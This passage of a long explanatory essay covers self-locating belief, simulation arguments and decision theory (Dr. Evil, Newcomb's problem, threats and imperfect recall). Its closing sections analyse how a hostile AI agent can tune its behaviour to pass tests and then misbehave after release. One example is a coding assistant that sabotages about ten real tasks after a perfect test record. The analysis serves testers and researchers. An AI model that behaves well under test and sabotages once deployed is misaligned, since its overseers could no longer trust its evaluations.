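A host with a finite computer couldn't carry out either scheme, so these stories don't create a problem for a case like Dr. Evil's, where the number of copies is known and finite. But they make it harder to regard indifference as a universal law of rationality.

Another worry is that Elga assumes the original and the copy have the same evidence because everything seems the same to them. *Externalists* believe that evidence can also depend on a person's actual surroundings. On Timothy Williamson's version, your evidence is connected to what you know. If Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, his evidence may rule out his being Dup, even though Dup feels equally sure. Weatherson claims only that fewer philosophers can accept Elga's principle than it might seem, not that this refutes Elga. Externalism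 is little help to a selfish person who might be Dup, because if Dup relies on it too, he refuses and the Force tortures him.

### Is there a right answer at all?

In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that rationality doesn't settle whether Dr. Evil should think he is the original or the copy. When you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your credences can reflect what you know about the physical process that determined when you woke. But no process placed Dr. Evil in one body rather than the other, so once all the physical facts about both men are fixed, no fact remains for his credence to reflect. According to Adlam, this undermines attempts to settle the question by comparison with coins and dice, where such a process exists.

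Adlam illustrates the point with a bet. Researchers make five copies of a person and randomly assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The copies spend a year in a coma, fed in proportion to their numbers, so their masses end up very different. On waking, before she can tell how heavy she is, each copy bets on her number. If the copies want the greatest total winnings, they should all bet on 1, because two of them will win. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should all bet on 10, provided the heaviest copy outweighs the two lightest combined. No experiment could show which policy reflects the correct credences, because the best bet depends on how much they care about each copy's winnings.

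Adlam concludes that, in practice, such credences measure how much we care about each person we might be. The claim that you are probably in a simulation should therefore begin "if you care equally about all subjectively identical copies of yourself". Dr. Evil's indifference to duplicates before he received the message then seems harder to dismiss. If he gives no weight to whoever is in Dup's position, the threat gives him no reason to comply.

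Defenders of indifference reply that if you are more confident that you are the original, your copy is equally confident of the same thing, and one of you is mistaken. Adlam answers that this is a problem only if there is a uniquely rational credence, which is the point in dispute. Still, Adlam's argument only leaves Dr. Evil free to assume he is safe, without giving him any reason to think so. Many people in his position would find that assumption hard to make when they might be tortured in ten minutes.

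The question remains open. *Realism about the external world* (2026) considers someone who knows that he will be scanned and simulated in many slightly different versions. It argues that current physics cannot determine what probability he should assign to being each version. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) lists the simulation hypothesis among the topics where it is hard to justify any specific probabilities of this kind.

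### Copies that aren't quite exact

Elga's principle covers only indistinguishable predicaments, and Weatherson shows that indistinguishability needs careful definition. A thousand Dakotas could be in a thousand cells whose colors run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, so gradually that nobody can tell any cell from the next. If neighboring cells always deserve equal credence, the Dakota in the green cell must think it just as likely that she is in the red one, although she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson suggests counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. But then no two Dakotas are in similar predicaments, so the principle does not apply to them.

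A standard this strict would also exclude most of the simulations people discuss. Carlsmith notes that even a highly detailed simulation of our century would presumably not reproduce anyone's experiences exactly. The simulated people would have different books on their shelves, for example. Someone could then accept Elga's principle, look at her own bookshelf, and conclude that she wasn't one of the simulated people.

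Carlsmith thinks this conclusion is too easy. Suppose you wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. A sign says that God has created nine simulated people and one unsimulated person, all in rooms like this, and has given each a different number from 1 to 10, drawn from a hat. Nobody else has a 3, so nobody shares your exact experience. Even so, your credence that you are simulated should apparently be 90%, because all ten people were equally likely to get the 3 and nine of them are simulated.

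Carlsmith uses this idea to separate two types of simulation argument. A *Type 1* argument, which is how he reads Bostrom's, starts from scientific claims about how much computing power an advanced civilization would have, and treats them as very likely to be true. One objection is that this is selectively skeptical. The argument relies on scientific claims about planet-sized computers, but the same science also supports the claim that the stars are real, which might be false in the low-compute simulations Bostrom describes. Another objection is that the argument undermines itself, since people in a simulation may have no good evidence about computers outside it.

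A *Type 2* argument doesn't depend on claims about computing power. It can use any class of observers, such as people who seem to live early in their civilization's history, that meets three conditions:

- Your evidence tells you that you belong to the class.
- If all you knew was that you belonged to the class and that a fraction *x* of its members were simulated, your credence that you were simulated should be *x*.
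- The rest of your evidence shouldn't change that credence.

If these conditions hold, you can't give much credence to being an unsimulated member of a class whose members are nearly all simulated. For example, if you think there is a 20% chance that simulated members outnumber unsimulated ones by 999,999 to 1, your credence both that they do and that you are unsimulated can be at most one in five million.

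Under the third condition, seeing the particular books on your shelf shouldn't change your credence that you are simulated, because they are no more likely to appear on an unsimulated shelf than on a simulated one. To support this, Carlsmith imagines a scientist about to press a button that will create a billion simulations of her present experience, exact except for the random specks of light in her visual field. A student tells her in a note that the scanner now captures the specks too. Carlsmith doubts that the note should make much difference to whether she thinks she is simulated.

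An externalist can still reject the third condition by holding that an unsimulated person has better evidence than a simulated one. Carlsmith concedes that he has no complete theory of evidence to rule this out. The argument also doesn't settle whether you should raise your credence that you are simulated or lower your credence that most people like you are. And it may apply too broadly. Carlsmith thinks it would apply even if most people with early-history experiences were simulated squid-people with tentacles, although you can see that you have no tentacles.

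In this scenario, a host doesn't need perfect copies. If the simulated harbor in the tribute example has slightly different waves from the real one, an original can't tell from the waves that she is real unless she knows what the real harbor's waves are like.

### The brain race

In the original story, the Force makes all the copies. Elga observes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by making some of his own. Before the message arrived, he could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state of mind matching his, and arranged for each to be tortured if it *surrendered*. On reading the message, he should be confident that he is one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender.

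Suppose there is one original, *m* copies who will be tortured for refusing, and *k* copies who will be tortured for surrendering. Let *T* be the cost of torture and *B* the worth of the plan to the original. By the indifference principle, Dr. Evil gives each of these *m* + *k* + 1 possibilities the same credence. If he cares only about himself, then

expected cost of refusing = *mT* / (*m* + *k* + 1)

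expected cost of surrendering = (*kT* + *B*) / (*m* + *k* + 1)

*B* appears only once because a copy who surrenders has no real bomb to give up. Surrender is better when *mT* is greater than *kT* + *B*. With made-up values of 10 for *T* and 5 for *B*, the race might go like this:

| Force's copies (*m*) | Dr. Evil's copies (*k*) | *mT* | *kT* + *B* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Surrender |
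| 1 | 300 | 10 | 3,005 | Refuse |
| 5,000 | 300 | 50,000 | 3,005 | Surrender |
| 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 | 20,000,005 | Refuse |

The condition can also be written as *m* − *k* > *B*/*T*. Only the size of the Force's lead matters, so either side can reverse the result by making enough additional copies.

Elga admits that he isn't entirely comfortable with this. If indifference is right, the fate of the Earth could depend on who manufactures more brains in vats, which seems odd. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* also describes it as somewhat unsettling that the principle favors situations with many duplicates of ourselves, but still uses it.

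A referee suggested to Elga a way to stop the race. Dr. Evil believes in the protective brains only because he remembers making them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the one who made them. Elga answers, as before, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil made the brains, but that every brain has it too.

Giving up exact equality wouldn't stop the race either. Suppose Dr. Evil thinks he is ten times as likely to be the original as to be any particular copy. Surrender is then better when *m* − *k* is greater than 10*B*/*T*, so the Force needs ten times the lead, but it can still reach it by making more copies. To escape, he would need either a credence in being the original that stayed high however many copies there were, or a policy of refusing such threats whatever he believed about who he was.

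## What do the main decision theories tell the inhabitants to do?

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem decides what to put in the boxes by simulating the chooser, then the chooser might be the simulated person, whose choice causes what goes into the boxes. Even a small chance of this can change what a decision theory recommends.

### Taking one box for causal reasons

Neal works out what this means for causal decision theory. Suppose the predictor runs one accurate simulation and the chooser's credence that she is the simulated person is 1/2, as the indifference principle implies. Taking one box instead of two then has these effects:

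| Who the chooser is | Effect on the real person's winnings |
|---|---|
| The real person | −$1,000 |
| The simulated person | +$1,000,000 |

On average, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking two (½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000). A causal decision theorist therefore takes one box. She usually takes two, but in both cases she picks the option she expects to cause the better outcome.

If someone's credence that she is simulated is *c*, taking one box is better whenever *c* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × $1,000, which is true of any *c* above 1/1001. Even someone 99% sure that she was the real person would take one box.

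Evidential decision theorists also take one box here, but they expect to gain more from it than causal theorists do. Neal calculates the evidential advantage as $999,000 times the predictor's accuracy. With a perfect predictor, that is twice the causal figure, because the evidential theorist counts her counterpart's probable choice as well as her own. If the predictor is right only half the time, her choice is no evidence about her counterpart's, and the two figures are the same.

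Neal uses this result to defend causal decision theory. He argues that near-perfect prediction requires a simulation. If so, causal reasoning favors taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect, and the strong intuition for one-boxing in that case is not evidence against the theory. When the predictor relies on statistics instead, Neal thinks taking both boxes is correct.

The calculation assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to have the money. She won't spend it herself, since the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. If she cares only about herself, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she should choose as if she were real, which for a causal theorist means taking both boxes.

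Neal finds it bizarre for a simulated person to be indifferent to the real one when their thoughts are nearly identical and she can never be sure that she isn't the real one. He even doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that we change from minute to minute, so someone who doesn't care about people who merely resemble her would have no reason to care about her own future. A selfish simulated person could reply that she will develop into her future self but not into the real participant.

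The result also changes if the predictor runs several simulations. In Neal's example, she runs three and goes by the majority. The chooser is then real with probability 1/4 and simulated with probability 3/4. A simulated chooser affects the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. If everyone takes one box with probability *p*, the causal advantage of one box is

¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

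If everyone is certain to take one box, *p* is 1 and the first term is zero, because no single simulation can change the majority. Each chooser would then prefer to take both boxes. Neal finds that the best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. On average, this earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

If everyone is certain to take both boxes, *p* is 0 and the first term is also zero. Causal reasoning then gives nobody a reason to change, and the real person leaves with only $1,000.

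### A demand from a selective threatener

The tribute example has a similar trap, even though the host runs only one simulation. A selective threatener sails only if the copies pay, and the originals then lose 10 shiploads of grain if they pay or 100 if they refuse. The copies care about the originals in the way that causal one-boxing requires.

Suppose the inhabitants' policy is to pay. The copies and the originals both read a demand, so an inhabitant who reads one has a credence of 1/2 that she is a copy. If she is a copy and refuses, the fleet never sails. If she is an original and refuses, the fleet is already there and burns the town. Counting losses as negative numbers, a causal theorist calculates:

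- Paying: ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−10) = −10
- Refusing: ½ × 0 + ½ × (−100) = −50

She pays.

Now suppose the policy is to refuse. The copies refuse, so the fleet stays at home and the originals never read a demand. Anyone reading one can therefore be certain that she is a copy. She refuses, because the originals then lose nothing, whereas if she paid, the fleet would sail to a town that will refuse, and the originals would lose 100.

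Causal reasoning therefore supports whichever policy the inhabitants have adopted. Decision theorists call a choice *ratifiable* if it still looks best to someone who expects to make it, and both policies are ratifiable.

Newcomb's problem with a single simulation has no such trap. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Can you control the past?* that a causal theorist who is confident that she and her counterpart will take both boxes still calculates that taking one box is better, by $499,500 whatever the counterpart does. In the tribute example, by contrast, the effect of a copy's payment depends on what the originals would do, and the chance of being an original depends on what the copies do.

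An undecided inhabitant can calculate when paying is better. Suppose each group would pay with probability *p*, independently of the other. The copies always read a demand, while the originals read one only with probability *p*. A copy who pays brings the fleet, and the originals then lose 100 − 90*p* on average. An original who pays saves 90. If the inhabitant counts each possible reader equally, as in the one-third answer to Sleeping Beauty, paying is better when 90*p* > 100 − 90*p*, that is, when *p* > 5/9.

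Someone who starts out 50% confident that people like her pay is just below that point. She expects to lose about 33 by refusing and 40 by paying, so she refuses, and expecting to refuse then strengthens her reasons for refusing. If she had started at 60%, the same reasoning would have led her to pay.

A policy-based theorist can decide without knowing who she is. She refuses, because the originals lose 10 if everybody pays and nothing if everybody refuses.

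An evidential theorist also refuses, because refusing is better news than paying. The copies are faithful, so if she refuses, her counterpart would too. In that case the fleet stays at home, the originals lose nothing, and she must be a copy. If she pays, her counterpart also pays and the originals lose 10.

The evidential theorist refuses only if copies exist. Suppose the outside actor can predict whether a community will pay by studying its history, without simulating anyone. Then anyone who reads a demand is an original, and the fleet is already in her harbor. She loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. Evidential and causal theorists both pay, and the outside actor foresees this, so it sends the fleet. The policy-based theorist still refuses, and the outside actor doesn't send the fleet because it foresees the refusal.

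With a fixed threatener, everybody pays. The fleet sails whatever the copies do, so a copy's choice makes no difference and an original saves 90 by paying. Here are all the verdicts:

| Theory | Fixed threatener | Selective threatener who uses a simulation | Selective threatener who predicts without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pay | Whichever she expects to do | Pay |
| Evidential | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
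| Policy-based | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

The table assumes that the outside actor is of the type described. It doesn't show whether real threateners would believe that someone will refuse.

### Two letters about termites

Carlsmith discusses two blackmail cases that show how evidential reasoning can cost people money or protect them. In one, you don't know whether your house has termites, which would do $1 million of damage.

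In the first case, which comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, an accurate predictor finds out whether your house has termites and may send you a letter asking for $1,000. She sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: you will pay when you receive it, or your house has termites. When the letter arrives, an evidential theorist pays, because people who get the letter and pay don't have termites. Causal and policy-based theorists refuse, because paying doesn't protect the house. People disposed to pay get termites as often as everyone else, and they also lose $1,000 whenever the predictor sends them the letter and their house has no termites.

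In Carlsmith's variation, the predictor writes to everyone once a year. Before sending each letter, she predicts whether you will pay, and she puts termites in your house if she thinks you won't. Evidential theorists pay and have no termites. Causal theorists reason that paying can't change whether the termites are already there, so they keep their $1,000 and get termites every year. Carlsmith finds paying more intuitive here than in the first case. The predictor is a fixed threatener, since she writes the same number of letters however people respond.

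If the predictor made her prediction by simulating you, this case would have the same structure and stakes as Newcomb's problem with a simulation. A causal theorist who thought she might be the simulated homeowner, and who cared about the real one's house, would pay. Believing she might be a copy can therefore lead a causal theorist to give in to a threat she would otherwise ignore, though in the tribute example the same belief can give her a reason to refuse.

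### When the threatener's type is unknown

Now suppose the inhabitants don't know which type of threatener they face, only that it is selective with probability *s* and fixed otherwise. A policy of paying loses 10 in either case. A policy of refusing loses nothing if the threatener is selective and 100 if it is fixed, so its expected loss is 100 × (1 − *s*). Refusing is the better policy only if this is less than 10, which requires *s* to be above 0.9.

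The threshold is high because the tribute is small compared with the damage. In general, refusing is better if *s* is greater than 1 − (tribute / damage). If the raiders could destroy only 20 shiploads instead of 100, the inhabitants should refuse if they thought the threatener was more likely than not to be selective.

A policy-based theorist follows this rule exactly. A causal theorist may not. If she expects everyone to pay, she pays whatever *s* is. If she expects everyone to refuse, there are three positions she could be in when she reads the demand:

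| Position | Relative weight | Effect of paying instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Copy, selective threatener | *s* | Originals lose 100 more |
| Copy, fixed threatener | 1 − *s* | None |
| Original, fixed threatener | 1 − *s* | Originals lose 90 less |

She keeps refusing as long as 100*s* exceeds 90 × (1 − *s*), which happens when *s* is above about 0.47. Between 0.47 and 0.9, she can therefore settle on refusing even though paying is the better policy. Above 0.9, she can settle on paying even though refusing is better.

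An evidential theorist's threshold depends on what she learns from reading a demand. If she thinks that reading one tells her nothing about the threatener's type, her threshold is 0.9. But if everybody refuses, two groups read a fixed threatener's demand and only one group reads a selective threatener's. If she counts every possible reader equally, reading a demand therefore raises her probability that the threatener is fixed. Her expected loss from refusing is then 200 × (1 − *s*) / (2 − *s*), and she refuses only if *s* is above about 0.95. If *s* is 0.92, she pays, although she would have preferred a policy of refusing before any demand arrived. The dispute about self-locating belief can thus change what she does, even when everyone agrees about the facts and the losses.

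### When causal reasoning permits the best policy

The tribute example raises the more general question of whether causal theorists can always justify the policy that is best in advance, given suitable beliefs about who they might be. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) answers this question for a large class of problems. In its model, an agent chooses a policy, possibly a randomized one, and other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, behave in ways that depend on that policy.

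One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is right only 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulated chooser takes one box. Before the toss, the expected winnings are $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing. The chooser's credence that they are the simulated person is 1/3 if they count all possible choosers equally, and 1/4 if they think that facing the choice tells them nothing about the coin. A causal theorist who cares about the real person's winnings should take one box if this credence is above 1/1001, so they take one box in either case.

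Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a result for problems in which the agent's policy affects the world only through exact copies of her. Suppose a causal theorist divides her credence among the positions she could be in according to the expected number of copies in each. The policy that is best in advance is then always ratifiable for her. Cooper and colleagues extend this in two steps:

- The result still holds if every predictor or twin behaves *as if* it ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and responded to what they did. This covers many relationships between the agent's policy and the rest of the world, but not all of them. For example, it excludes a twin whose chance of cooperating varies with the square root of the agent's.
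- It also holds for any relationship that is smooth, in the mathematical sense of being differentiable. Cooper and colleagues show how to assign suitable self-locating credences in these cases, whether or not anyone runs a simulation. Their method also has to adjust what the agent thinks her act would bring about in each position.

In each case, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that no small shift toward another action would improve, judged in advance. This explains what happened with the selective threatener. If everyone pays with probability *p*, the fleet sails with probability *p*, and the originals then lose 10 with probability *p* and 100 otherwise. Their expected loss is

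*p* × (10*p* + 100(1 − *p*)) = 100*p* − 90*p*².

This is 0 if nobody pays and 10 if everybody does, but it peaks at about 28 when *p* is 5/9. A community that always pays would do better if it always refused, but worse if it refused only occasionally, because the fleet would still nearly always sail and would sometimes meet a refusal. Paying is therefore ratifiable, and so is paying with probability 5/9, which is the worst policy available.

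Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twin sisters, one of whom must choose twice without remembering the first time. Causal reasoning permits the other sister to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy, or about 0.36, which is the worst. It also permits her never to cooperate. The theorems guarantee that a causal theorist can justify the best policy to herself, but not that she will choose it.

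The guarantee can also fail altogether. In one of the paper's examples, a predictor gives you a bottle of wine, which she has poisoned if she predicted any chance that you would drink it. Drinking the wine is worth 1 to you and being poisoned is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose you expect never to drink the wine. If you are the real person, the wine is safe, and drinking it would gain you 1. If you are the predictor's model of that person, your choice makes no difference, because the real person won't drink anyway. You should therefore drink, according to causal reasoning. But the predictor leaves the wine alone only if the probability that you drink is zero, and poisons it if that probability is even slightly higher.

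Cooper and colleagues prove that no self-locating credences can make the policy of never drinking ratifiable, provided that they meet two reasonable conditions. The first is that if there is a chance that an exact copy of you exists, you give some credence to being that copy and think that your act makes it more likely to act the same way. The second is that you give no credence to situations that have no chance of occurring.

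Their results also require that the agent can randomize, and that each copy does so independently. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted you wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box you buy, you lose 25 cents on average. But before considering your own choice, you must think that at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. A causal theorist therefore expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box.

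The seller can make the loss certain by offering, the day before the sale, to cancel it for 20 cents. A causal theorist knows that she would otherwise buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays.

Suppose the seller predicts accurately by simulating you, you care about the real buyer's money, and you can't randomize. If you plan to buy box 1 and you are real, the money is in box 2, so you should switch. If you are simulated, you should also switch, because your choosing box 2 would put money in box 1, which the real buyer is about to take. The same reasoning applies if you plan to buy box 2. If you plan to buy nothing and you are real, both boxes contain $3, so you should buy one. If you are simulated, your choice makes no difference, because the real buyer won't buy anything. Whatever you plan, you have a reason to change it, even though buying nothing would be safe.

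### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith accepts that a causal decision theorist takes one box if she might be the simulation and cares about the real person. But he gives four reasons for thinking that this doesn't rescue causal decision theory in general.

Carlsmith's first objection concerns selfish people. Suppose each version of you cares only about herself, and you are 99% sure that both will take two boxes. If you are the simulation, you get nothing either way. If you are real, one box is worth $10,000 and both are worth $11,000. If you are equally likely to be either, taking one box is worth $5,000 on average and taking both is worth $5,500, so you take both. One might object that you ought to care about the real person. Carlsmith replies that this criticizes your preferences, whereas the purpose of a decision theory is to determine how to act on whatever preferences you have.

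The tribute example avoids this objection only because the copies in it care about the originals. If the inhabitants were selfish, a causal theorist who expected everyone to refuse would know from a selective threatener's demand that she was a copy, and would have no reason either to refuse or to pay. If she expected everyone to pay, she would still pay in case she was an original.

Carlsmith's second objection is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical, deterministic computer programs, each of which wants money only for itself. Each can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. Because they receive the same inputs, they will make the same choice, and each will end up with either $1 million or $1,000. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the $1,000. A causal theorist takes it anyway. Being unsure which program she is doesn't change her choice, because taking the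 money makes her $1,000 richer either way. Carlsmith would still cooperate even if the programs knew which was which, say by the colors of their hats, as long as their choices remained closely correlated.

His third objection is that a predictor might not use a simulation at all, but might instead look at your genes or observe many people like you. Neal can accept this, because he thinks you should take both boxes in such cases. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is certain to behave exactly as you do, perhaps you should treat it as a copy of yourself, even if it is only a prediction in somebody's mind. But someone who knows that the predictor only ran a genetic test would find it hard to believe that she might be the test result. In that case, the self-locating credences seem to be introduced mainly to produce the desired answer.

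Carlsmith says that worries about being simulated aren't what persuades him to take one box. He imagines playing Newcomb's problem repeatedly with toy money, trying every trick he can think of, and finding the opaque box full whenever he takes only that one. By the time the real money appeared, he would feel sure that taking one box meant getting a million dollars, without having wondered how the predictor did it. A causal theorist may not share these intuitions. Carlsmith admits that the argument works best when the predictor has a very detailed model of him, which is when the possibility of being simulated is hardest to dismiss.

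These objections count against causal decision theory as a general account of rational choice. They are weaker in this scenario, where a host really does simulate the inhabitants and they can't tell whether they are the simulated ones.

### The button that makes a thousand copies

In the tribute example, the inhabitants' policy determines whether the originals ever read a demand. A choice can also determine whether there are any copies. In the forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a user called pallas describes a woman at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates a thousand simulated copies of her, each facing what looks like the same choice. The copies' buttons create nobody. Everyone involved is selfish, and since they are all identical, they all press the same button. The payoffs are:

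| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

You are at the computer and don't know whether you are the original. Pressing "sim" gets you 0.1 more either way, so a causal decision theorist presses it.

An evidential theorist presses "not sim" if they treat their choice as evidence about whether they are a copy. If you press "sim", there are a thousand copies and one original, so you are almost certainly a copy, and your expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001, or about 0.2. If you press "not sim", there are no copies, so you must be the original, and you get 0.9.

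Commenters on the post disagree about whether this makes sense. One compares it to destroying the evidence for global warming so that everyone will expect a smaller catastrophe. Another points out that the argument for "sim", that pressing it is better whoever you are, is the same kind that supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who rejects that reasoning in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to accept it here. A third thinks the answer depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If a copy has as much claim as the original to be your future self, pressing "sim" gives you a thousand futures in which you are poorly paid.

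For a policy-based theorist, the answer depends on whose payoffs the policy is meant to serve. The original gets more if everyone presses "sim", and the group's total payoff is also higher, at 201 against 0.9. The average payoff per person is higher if everyone presses "not sim", but only because the people who would get low payoffs never exist.

The evidential arguments for pressing "not sim" and for refusing tribute look alike, since each choice is good news partly because of what it implies about who you are. But the inhabitants' refusal of a selective threatener saves the originals 10 shiploads of grain, whereas pressing "not sim" gets the woman 0.9 instead of 1 and benefits nobody else, unless never having existed counts as a benefit to the copies.

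## What happens when the outside party tests copies before it acts?

The raiders in the tribute example read a forecast based on copies and then decide whether to sail. Game theorists study the general case, in which one party runs copies of an agent, watches them, and then decides how to treat the original. The agents in their models are usually computer programs, since anyone who has a program can copy it exactly and erase its memory.

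### One rule for every occasion

An agent has *imperfect recall* if it forgets things it used to know. In an extreme form called *absentmindedness*, it can face the same decision several times without knowing whether it has faced it before. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, showed how much care such cases need, and their absentminded driver became the standard example. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), the driver must take the second highway exit to get home, but the exits look alike, and when he reaches the second he won't remember passing the first.

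Suppose the first exit is worth 0 to him, getting home is worth 4, and missing both exits and sleeping in a motel is worth 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability *x* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*x*(1 − *x*) + *x*², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *x* is 2/3.

When he reaches an exit, he may doubt this plan. Under the plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so if he weights each exit by how often he reaches it, his credence that he is at the first is 3/5. If he now uses that credence to recalculate the best *x* for both exits, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox here. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but don't conflict. At an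 exit, the driver can choose only what to do there. If he assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit, driving on and exiting both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

A program that someone tests in simulation and then releases is in much the same position. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) point out that the released program generally can't access what the simulated one knew. If it also can't tell a test from reality, it has to follow the same rule in both. The best rule may then involve choosing at random, which an agent that acts alone and forgets nothing never needs to do.

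This only works if the forgetting is real. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that people can't prove they have forgotten something, and that a program could keep a hidden copy of what it learned unless some technology prevented it.

### The test-then-release problem

In the testing problem that *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* studies, an agent that ever acts badly in a simulated test isn't released and gets 0. A released agent gets *g* for acting well and *b* for acting badly, where "well" and "badly" are from the tester's point of view. If *b* is larger than *g*, the agent's aims conflict with the tester's. With *m* tests and probability *x* of acting well on each occasion, the agent expects

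*x*ᵐ × (*xg* + (1 − *x*)*b*).

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the second is what it expects after release. If *g* is 1 and *b* is 4, the best *x* is 4*m* / (3(*m* + 1)), up to a maximum of 1:

| Tests | Best *x* | Chance of release | Chance of acting badly once released | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 67% | 33% | 1.33 |
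| 2 | 8/9 | 79% | 11% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |

With one test, this is exactly the driver's problem.

Three tests are enough because they leave an agent that always acts well with no reason to act badly just once. It could be on any of four occasions. Acting badly would gain it 3 on the real one, but on each of the three tests it would lose the 1 it was going to get after release, so the gains and losses cancel out. In general, if *g* is positive, the agent always acts well once *m* is at least *b*/*g* − 1.

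The selective threatener in the tribute example poses the same problem with negative payoffs. There is one test, acting "well" means paying, and "release" means the fleet sails, so *g* is −10 and *b* is −100. The best *x* is then 0, so the inhabitants want to fail the test.

### What a tester learns from a pass

Testing can help the tester in two ways, which Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) call *screening* and *disciplining* in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*. Screening catches hostile agents before release. Disciplining makes them behave better even if they are never caught. In the table above, going from one test to three improves discipline but worsens screening, until every hostile agent passes and none misbehaves.

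The balance depends on how the agent feels about being released and acting well. Chen and colleagues assume it would rather not be released at all, which makes *g* negative. With *b* still at 4, and each agent following its own best rule, these are the chances of passing every test:

| Tests | *g* = 1 | *g* = 0 | *g* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 79% | 44% | 28% |
| 3 | 100% | 42% | 22% |
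| 10 | 100% | 39% | 4% |

When *g* is −1, the agent never acts well more than 80% of the time, because if it did, it would expect to lose by being released. Enough tests will therefore catch nearly all such agents. When *g* is 0, the agent's chance of passing never falls below about 37%, however many tests there are.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies the *g* = 0 case to an AI coding assistant that faces 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real tasks. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is hostile. If a hostile assistant wrote insecure code in a fixed 1% of tasks, a perfect test record would reduce the odds that it was hostile to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic hostile assistant would choose to write insecure code in only about 0.1% of tasks. It would have a 37% chance of passing every test,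 and would then sabotage about ten real tasks on average. After a perfect record, the company should therefore still see about a 27% chance that the assistant is hostile.

Chen and colleagues also ask whether the tester needs to bind itself in advance. Suppose it promises to release any agent that acts well in at least 79% of a very large number of tests. A hostile agent with *b* = 4 and *g* = −1 will then act well just over 79% of the time, both in the tests and after release. If good conduct is valuable enough, the tester gains even from releasing hostile agents. Without a binding promise, a tester who expected to gain from a hostile agent would release it whatever it did in the tests, so the agent would have no reason to behave. The tester can still screen agents without the promise, but it can't do better than if it recognized hostile agents and rejected them all.

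A tester can also create uncertainty without making the agent forget anything, by choosing the number of tests at random. This works about as well with a binding promise, but is useless without one. On the last possible occasion, the agent would know that it isn't in a test and would act badly, so a tester who doesn't already trust it won't release it then. The previous occasion then becomes the last possible one, and the same reasoning applies to it.

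### Finding the best rule

A tester might also use several kinds of test and give the agent several tasks after release. An agent may then behave perfectly in one kind of situation because it hopes to misbehave in another. The best rule for such problems can be very hard to compute. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* compares methods for finding good rules on 61 problems, some about testing, some about privacy and some randomly generated.

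Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best answer if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. The other methods start from a random rule and keep adjusting it to improve the result. The goal is a rule that no small change would improve, which is the kind a causal theorist finds ratifiable. These methods found an equally good rule on every testing problem that Gurobi solved, but found worse ones on some of the random problems. The fastest were usually versions of *regret matching*, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better. On the largest testing problem, one version took 7 minutes, compared with 45 for ordinary gradient descent.

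The paper's simplest testing example shows how such a search could go wrong. The tester runs at most two tests, and before each one it decides to go ahead with probability 4/5. The agent gets 10 for acting badly after release and 1 for acting well. Its best rule is to act well about 55% of the time, which gets it 2.43 on average. Always acting badly gets it 2 on average, because the tester releases it without testing one time in five.

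An agent that expects always to act badly would lose by acting well just once, because it would give up 1.8 on average in cases where the tester skips the tests and gain only 1.6 in cases where a single good act gets it released. Always acting badly is therefore ratifiable too. But a gradual search reaches that rule only if it starts from a rule of acting well less than about 2% of the time, so a random start will usually avoid it. The paper also constructs artificial problems in which the methods nearly always end up with a very bad rule.

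### When the outside actor has to pay to look

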